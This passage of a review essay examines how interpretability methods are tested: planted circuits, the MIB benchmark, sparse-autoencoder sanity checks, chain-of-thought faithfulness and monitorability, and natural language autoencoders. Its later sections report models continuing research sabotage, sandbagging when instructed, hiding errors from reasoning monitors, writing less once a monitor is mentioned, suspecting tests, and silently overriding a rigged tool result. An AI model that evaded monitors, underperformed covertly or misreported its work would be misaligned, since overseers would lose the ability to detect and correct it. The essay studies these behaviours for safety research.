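A photograph with holes in it looks like nothing in the training data, so the output may fall either because the model lost the evidence it was using or because the damaged image is unfamiliar. Likewise, setting a homeowner's income to zero on a loan application produces an applicant unlike any the network was trained on, so the output is weak evidence of how the network uses income for real people. Filling the gap with an average value can also create odd combinations. Retraining the network on damaged data makes such inputs familiar, but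 it produces a different network from the one being tested.

Deletion scores can also depend on more than what a network has learned. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that maps from a completely randomised image classifier scored slightly better on deletion than maps of pure noise, apparently because the network's architecture alone affects the map. A score slightly better than noise is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects what the network learned.

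Interchange interventions partly avoid this problem, because they replace an internal value only with one that the network computes for another input. The combination of the new value with the network's other internal values may still be unnatural, which matters a good deal for the learned interventions discussed below.

### Networks with known workings

Tracr compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows which components carry out each step. But compiled weights look quite unlike trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train networks to contain a chosen circuit. Their training rewards the network when interchange interventions at the chosen places have the effects the circuit's algorithm predicts, and stops components outside the circuit from affecting the output.

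In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Circuit-finding methods then scored every connection in the network for importance. The researchers measured success as the chance that a connection inside the circuit scores higher than one outside it, so a perfect method gets 1 and random scoring gets about 0.5.

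The obvious way to score a connection is to swap its value for one from another input and measure the change in the output. This is slow because it takes a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the changes at once. The best version of it scored 0.81, and most other methods that score single connections got between 0.71 and 0.78. The exact method got only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together well.

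No method completely recovered even a human-designed circuit, and the method that measured individual effects most carefully gave the worst result.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The network with the planted circuit is one of five models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues built to compare methods under the same conditions. The other four are ordinary language models: GPT-2 Small (117 million weights), Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 (8 billion weights). The main tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Anyone can submit a method to be scored on private test data.

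In the first of MIB's two tracks, methods look for circuits. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so the benchmark tests whether a proposed circuit behaves like the whole model when the researcher swaps everything outside it. The measure is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the whole network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component swapped out. A circuit with $f = 1$ has the same preference as the model. The benchmark measures $f$ for circuits of many sizes, starting from 0.1% of the connections, and averages the distance from 1.

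Random circuits were about 0.7 away. The best method overall, a form of attribution patching, was 0.01 to 0.04 away on indirect object identification and 0.22 away on the harder science questions.

A second score averages $f$ and counts higher values as better, which suits someone looking for the parts that help with a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a later competition using the benchmark, lists a value of 3.2 for one method on Gemma-2. Circuits with a score like that favor the right answer about three times as strongly as the model does, so they are good at the task but poor descriptions of the model.

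The other track tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside an activation. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 as people do must carry a 1. If the method has found where the model stores the carry, replacing it with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score, interchange accuracy, is how often the model's output matches such predictions.

One way to find the variable is with a learned rotation, a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). Another is to learn which of the model's own neurons to swap. Mueller and colleagues also applied this selection to the features of publicly available SAEs, and as a baseline they swapped the whole activation. Some of their scores, averaged over layers, are:

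| Model and variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, position of the right choice (colours) | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1, position of the right choice (science) | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1, country a city is in | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1, carried 1 in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

DAS has an advantage because only DAS uses the hypothesis being tested to build its features. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fair, and the SAE features were generally no better and often worse. This is disappointing because SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons. However, the result covers only variables that researchers had already named, and many people use SAEs to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

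### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Researchers usually rely on automated scoring to judge features that nobody has named in advance. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the feature gets a high score if the predictions are right.

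Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the idea of the 2018 randomisation test to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. As a control, they fed a model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the scores fell to about chance.

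A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but its input text is full of patterns. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and predict, and a random network may preserve enough of the input for an SAE to find it. Heap and colleagues counted how many distinct words activated each feature. Features from random networks tended to activate on one word or a few, while features from later layers of trained networks activated on a wider range, as features for abstract concepts would. The automated score does not reflect this difference.

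Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest, mostly on activations from Gemma-2. In another version, they let the directions move during training, but only within a fixed distance of their random starting points.

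These handicapped SAEs came close to normal ones. They scored 0.87 to the normal SAEs' 0.90 for automated descriptions, 0.69 to 0.72 for identifying a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, and 0.73 to 0.72 for editing facts, such as which country a city is in, without changing others.

The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than these figures suggest, because the closest matches mostly come from the softer version, which allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, this leaves plenty of room to learn. With the directions completely frozen, editing scores fell to about 0.6, and the share of activation variance that one type of SAE could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Normal SAEs therefore learn something that random directions lack. But completely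 random directions matched them at identifying concepts from a single feature (0.70 each in one comparison), probably because one of tens of thousands of features will fit almost any concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth, TopK, which activates the same number of features for every input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered three of the 3,200. These results are worrying for an auditor looking for something a model does once in a million conversations, though the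 artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones.

### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

DAS did best on MIB, but it finds its directions by searching for swaps that work, so in principle it could find a swap that produces the right answer by a route the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen with a network of three neurons.

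The network copies its input, $x$, to its output. Its three neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third neuron passes the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the neurons hold (1, 0, 1) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run. Suppose a researcher swaps only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between the first and second neurons. These two values add up to 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, so the swap adds 2 to each base value to make the sums match, which gives (3, 2, 1). The variation in the useless first neuron has now activated the dormant second one. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher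 had swapped the third neuron.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name comes first, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, which should have made no difference, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. By contrast, a direction they found in the residual stream, the model's main channel between layers, kept nearly all its effect in the same check.

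Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the check also rejects correct findings. Applied to the third neuron, which does carry the signal, it removes 80% of the effect, and the output in the example becomes 1.8 instead of 5. They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2, because the swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. A method can halve a preference without changing any answers if the preference was tiny to begin with. In a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it only on that pair, so the experiment didn't show whether the direction would work on new ones.

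Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument about answers, noting that several components often contribute to one decision, so three layers with an effect of this size would be enough to change it. Both sides accept the arithmetic of the three-neuron network, and Wu and colleagues regard a dormant route as a real fact about the network. But the claim that this layer provides the model with information about which name came first is a claim about ordinary runs, and a route that is dormant in ordinary runs cannot support it. Makelov and colleagues seem to be right on that point, even if their check is unreliable.

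Later work has made it easier to tell when a learned direction is credited with too much. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine why swapping a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than swapping all of it. On one benchmark, swapping the part learned by DAS typically had two to three times the effect of a full swap. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the layer would have to push back by roughly 55%.

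The excess comes largely from how researchers train DAS, usually by rewarding ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of the full swap, or of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Researchers could routinely compare each learned direction with a full swap at the same place, since this takes little compute. The scores in the table above should be interpreted differently, though, because MIB requires one variable to change while others stay fixed, and a full swap changes them all.

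*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that interventions can push activations outside their normal range, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes activates a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion weights. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could turn them off to see which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", DAS relied mainly on the planted pathways for 81–100% of its successes, except with one type of pathway designed to be hard to detect.

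Measuring how unusual the altered activation looked did not help identify these false successes. It worked better to rerun the model with every later neuron held within its normal range and check whether the answer stayed the same. This test worked well unless the pathway used an unusual combination of individually normal values.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose to about 30% on one task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions where the real signal probably lay. False successes of this kind therefore look rare in ordinary use, at least in models of this size. Pathways built from normal-looking values could still be common, because no version of the test detects them reliably.

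### From planted circuits to large models

A method that does well on a planted circuit may not do well on a trained model, even for the same task. Attribution patching has to replace the values it removes, for example with their average or with the values from another input. On Mueller and colleagues' planted circuit, averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). On GPT-2 Small, the circuits found with averages were 0.29 away from the model's behaviour, while those found with values from another input were only 0.03 away. Exact patching did worse than random on the planted circuit but came within 0.02 of the model's behaviour on GPT-2 Small.

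Part of the reversal may come from the scoring. Researchers can check whether a method finds the right connections in a planted circuit, but for GPT-2 they can only test whether the proposed circuit behaves like the model. They do this by swapping in values from another input, which favours methods that work the same way. If the scoring explains the reversal, a circuit can behave like the model without containing the right connections. Otherwise, rankings from planted circuits do not carry over to GPT-2.

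Planted circuits are also simpler than real ones. InterpBench trains its models so that nothing outside the circuit affects the output, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues found that Pythia models carry the same information along several redundant routes. Mueller and colleagues remark that tasks with hand-made circuits are fairly simple, because someone has to write the circuit down. Such tests can't cover a task like drafting a legal argument, because nobody can write down how a large model does it.

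A failed search is especially hard to interpret in a trained model. When Gemma-2 did addition, every method scored close to chance at locating the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not carry at all, or may store the carry in a form that these methods cannot find. With a planted circuit, they could have checked which explanation was right. Similarly, an auditor who searches a large model for a dangerous mechanism and finds nothing cannot tell from that result whether the mechanism is absent or the methods missed it.

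## Tests of explanations written in ordinary language

Text is the most convenient kind of interpretation because anyone can read a chain of thought, while reading a circuit diagram takes training. It is also the easiest to believe too soon, since language models can write fluent, sensible reasons for almost any answer. Researchers have no planted circuit to compare the text with, so they set up cases where they know one fact about how the model reached its answer and check whether the text includes it.

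### The hint test

In the usual version, the researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the clue probably caused the switch. The researcher then looks for a mention of the clue in the chain of thought.

Suppose 30 out of 100 answers switch to B when the clue is added, and the reasoning mentions the clue in 12 of those 30, or 40%. The other 70 answers don't count, because the clue may have had no effect on them. Models answer a little differently from one run to the next, so a careful researcher also repeats the original question without the clue. If five of the 30 answers would have switched to B anyway, they are excluded because the clue didn't cause the switch, and the rate becomes 12 out of 25, or 48%.

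*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises an influential early result by Turpin and colleagues (2023), in which language models took answers from superficial cues in the prompt and used the chain of thought to rationalise them. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. If the answer stays the same after such edits, it probably did not depend on the reasoning, although the model might also have silently corrected an inserted mistake. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of newer models, notes that faithfulness measured in this way varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as with the model.

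Planted hints are artificial, and real users may rarely supply anything like them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with no hints added. One sign is contradictory answers. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when the rivers are swapped in the question, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments is probably not the real reason for the answer. A single pair could be an ordinary mistake, so a consistent pattern is better evidence.

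Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, do better on these tests. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training, though the experiment used only hints about the user's opinion. The study of unhinted benchmarks also found reasoning models more faithful, though not entirely faithful.

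Parcalabescu and Frank, whom *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites, object that all such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. This is a fair objection. The hint test can show that a chain of thought left out something that mattered, but a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else.

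### Faithful, or informative enough to monitor

A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. A chain-of-thought monitor, an automated system that is often another language model, reads this reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It can work if the reasoning contains enough to reveal the misbehaviour, a property that researchers call monitorability.

A model's written reasoning can be faithful without being easy to monitor, or the reverse. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are an example of the reverse. Anthropic had the model continue a task whose earlier steps had already compromised a piece of research in small ways. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a late version of the model continued the sabotage in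 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, its outputs were much more likely to be at odds with its written reasoning. This mismatch counts as unfaithfulness, but someone who reads the reasoning may learn about sabotage that is not apparent from the output.

People who need the reasons for a decision have a good case for demanding faithful explanations. If a language model refuses a loan and its reasoning mentions the applicant's postcode along with nine other things, a monitor for postcodes will flag it, but the applicant still can't tell which of the ten mattered. A monitor is also likely to miss problems its builders did not think of, whereas a faithful account would include them.

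The argument for monitorability is that it is achievable, whereas no chain of thought can be completely faithful. It is also easier to measure. Researchers arrange for a model to misbehave, count how often the monitor catches it (the monitor's recall), and check how many runs without misbehavior the monitor flags. There is also some reason to expect good results, because training mostly rewards a reasoning model's final answer and does not directly supervise its reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things, such as an intention to cheat, that training has removed from the answer.

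*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, divides the tests into three kinds. Intervention tests resemble the hint test, except that a monitor has to work out from the reasoning how a change to the prompt affected the model. In process tests, the monitor has to identify the method the model used, and in outcome-property tests it has to identify a feature of the result, such as a hidden fault in a program. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a suite of 13 such evaluations in 24 environments.

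Monitorability seems the better standard for catching dangerous behaviour, but it depends on the particular model and monitor, so it may not carry over to a new model.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

A monitor is useful only while a model does its incriminating reasoning in writing and has little control over what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control, and presented this as reassuring. Six months later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which has a good deal more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

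| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a rule about how to write its reasoning | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems it can solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate errors that a monitor caught from the reasoning, after instructions to hide them | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The UK government's AI Security Institute made the first two measurements. The minutes are how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. For the last row, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

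All three rows measure what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and in the last row OpenAI had told the models to hide their errors. One experiment comes closer to measuring a tendency. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy computer system, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt mentioned the monitor but did not ask Astra to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and this monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught all of them.

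Seeing the model's actions helps much less to detect deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have given the right one. On the test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system caught almost no deliberate underperformance in either model. The company concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably.

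OpenAI also looked for reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It gave Astra long programming tasks and told it to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem while doing them. It chose problems that Astra could solve only by writing out 1,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Astra solved some of them, but the monitor always detected the hidden reasoning. OpenAI infers that a model cannot yet hide misbehaviour that requires written reasoning.

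*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the release, objects that written reasoning can help with a misdeed without revealing it. For example, a revolutionary can still use a notebook for train times even if the secret police read it. This seems a serious gap in OpenAI's inference. The maths test covers only cases where the necessary reasoning itself reveals what the model is doing, and the monitor in that test was looking specifically for a maths problem. The range of tasks that need no written reasoning is also growing quickly, if the figure of 30.9 minutes is roughly right.

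The cause of the decline is disputed. Astra makes some use of "recurrent depth", passing activations through the same layers more than once so that it can do more computation before it writes anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on X that monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI staff mainly blame the model's greater general ability. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that the drop is too large for the trend. It adds that the model's control over its reasoning has increased, although OpenAI's March research found that reinforcement learning reduces such control. If general ability is the cause, every stronger model will be harder to monitor, but companies could avoid a problem caused by the design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step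 computation a design allows without writing anything down, which companies could publish for each model.

Outsiders often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. In the UK institute's longest simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. The institute's staff could generally follow the raw reasoning, but it was more compressed than in earlier models and contained more unclear phrases.

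### How a natural language autoencoder works

A model's activations may contain information that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns those activations into text, so it does not depend on what the model writes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call its two halves the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, and the researchers insert the scaled activation where one of the prompt's words would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor reads only these passages. It keeps the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation.

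Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer cannot, because its output consists of separate words and the error does not pass back through them smoothly. It learns by reinforcement learning instead: it tries out descriptions, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely.

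A fresh copy of a language model has not been trained to read an activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". They cut passages of text off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize which features of each passage a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Reinforcement learning follows, with a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its state after the warm start.

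The score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

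### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The loss does not reward explanations for being true. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs without the warm start moved in that direction, with the text becoming garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer could also copy out the input, and it does so in part, but the input is usually too long to copy in full.

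To check for codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the information were in the exact wording or order, paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French should ruin the reconstruction. These changes made little difference, and their effect did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions harmed the reconstruction much more, but both changes also remove ordinary content. The test is fairly convincing evidence that these NLAs do not use a code, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce one.

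False claims are the more practical problem. The verbalizer loses nothing by making a false claim if the reconstructor ignores it, and a false claim that is nearly right may even help. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. That name points the reconstructor towards Korean history about as well as a true statement would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence of this effect when they deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the passage harmed it more than removing unrelated false ones.

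They also had another language model compare the claims in the descriptions with the input text. False claims were common, and about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes. But these patterns come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. We don't know whether they also hold for the claims people want an NLA for, which are about the model's reasoning.

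The warm start is another reason for caution, because it teaches the verbalizer to write what another model imagined a language model would be thinking. Its descriptions would therefore tend to resemble thoughts even if the activations contained nothing of the kind. An NLA that scores 0.7 may also still omit a lot, since Korznikov and colleagues' sparse autoencoders reproduced most of the variance in artificial activations but missed most of the features. Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models that may be unable to describe a trigger planted in them, although other methods can detect it.

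### Changing the model by editing a description

Some evidence about the model's reasoning comes from interventions. Given a first line that ends with "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

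$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had found the rhyme planning.

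The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit may have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. Another experiment, also a kind of hint test, avoids this problem. A user asks for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) includes a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward.

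The written output therefore fails the hint test, but the NLA's descriptions do refer to the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions and steered the model with the difference at a single point in the prompt. Odd answers became much more common, more so than after steering with a random direction, and every answer was still a number. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it seems to have changed something the model uses to choose its answer. This is the best causal evidence for NLAs, but small changes to the prompt alter the original behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

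### Detecting unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than it would in real use. Developers can easily spot the model's suspicion if the model writes it down, but it may not do so. Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make that belief more or less likely and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 points from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if a grading model found suspicion of a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

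- They compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model had never voiced any suspicion. Of 50 real programming sessions, it flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction that separates prompts announcing a test from matched prompts that do not. The flags increased or decreased as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
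- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The flags decreased or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The flag rates mean little on their own, because flagging a response on the basis of any one of 50 descriptions is an arbitrary rule. On a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses than reading the model's own words did, because the sample often missed the short passage where the model said it suspected a test. Anthropic reports flags on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, but this does not show that the model believed it was in a test 26% of the time.

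It is also hard to distinguish suspicion of being tested from recognition of a familiar problem. Some descriptions mention SWE-bench by name, which might mean only that the problem resembles others in the training data. Comparing tests with real use would give the same result in either case, and so would the experiment with rewritten prompts. The steering experiment shows that the NLA responds to changes in the activations even when the prompt stays the same. None of the three shows that the suspicion affected the model's behavior.

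In a later Anthropic measurement, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored whether internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice. They were in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This seems right, because a reader who learns that a model often suspects a test still doesn't know how much worse it would behave without the suspicion.

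### Two diagnoses

NLAs have been most convincing as a source of guesses that researchers then check by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it, and rarely to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the references began before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

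The model seemed to be treating the users as foreigners writing in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the model's training data included conversations in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The examples are strong corroboration because finding them did not rely on reading activations, but only retraining the model without them would show that they caused the behaviour.

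In the other case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and they contributed more to the output than the feature for the tool's answer.

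The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the conflict and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports their account of where the answer came from, but it is not evidence for or against their reading of the model's intentions, which rests on the NLA alone.

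The amount of compute required limits this method. Describing one activation takes hundreds of tokens, so it is impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model of moderate size, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Activation oracles

Another way to get text from activations is to ask questions about them. An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers in words. Training it requires questions with known answers. In one dataset, an assistant is instructed to build a logical paradox out of quantum mechanics. Researchers take activations from the resulting conversation and train the oracle to answer questions about the conversation, such as how the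 assistant engages the user.

An oracle is more convenient for someone who already knows what to ask. NLAs are better for finding surprises, since few people would think to ask whether Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may say yes because that sounds plausible, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian was given no such cue.

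Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rephrasing a question changed their scores by about ten percentage points. The oracles also invented things. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one explained the assistant's answer with an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. These oracles were trained on only one narrow set of questions, so better ones may be possible, but the researchers note that earlier work had found both faults.

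They also tested whether NLA training produces better oracles. Oracles started from an NLA's verbalizer beat those started from an ordinary copy of the model, but more NLA training did not reliably help. A method that uses less compute, which first trains the model to reproduce the words that came just before an activation, often did as well. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the model to turn activations into text of any kind, rather than from the reconstruction loss.

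Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, also with a verbalizer and a reconstructor, at about the same time. This is some evidence that the idea does not depend on one laboratory's setup, though it does not confirm the findings about Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can repeat the tests for hidden codes and false claims on those models. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Opus 4.6 because Anthropic keeps its activations private.

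## Comparisons of neurons, features, circuits and text as units of explanation

A network can have faithful descriptions at many levels of abstraction, so researchers can't use a test of faithfulness to choose a level. They have to ask instead which units people can understand, how many units there are, and what the units leave out. The oldest choice is the neuron, which every network already has, whereas researchers must construct features, circuits and written descriptions.

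### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. At Anthropic, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

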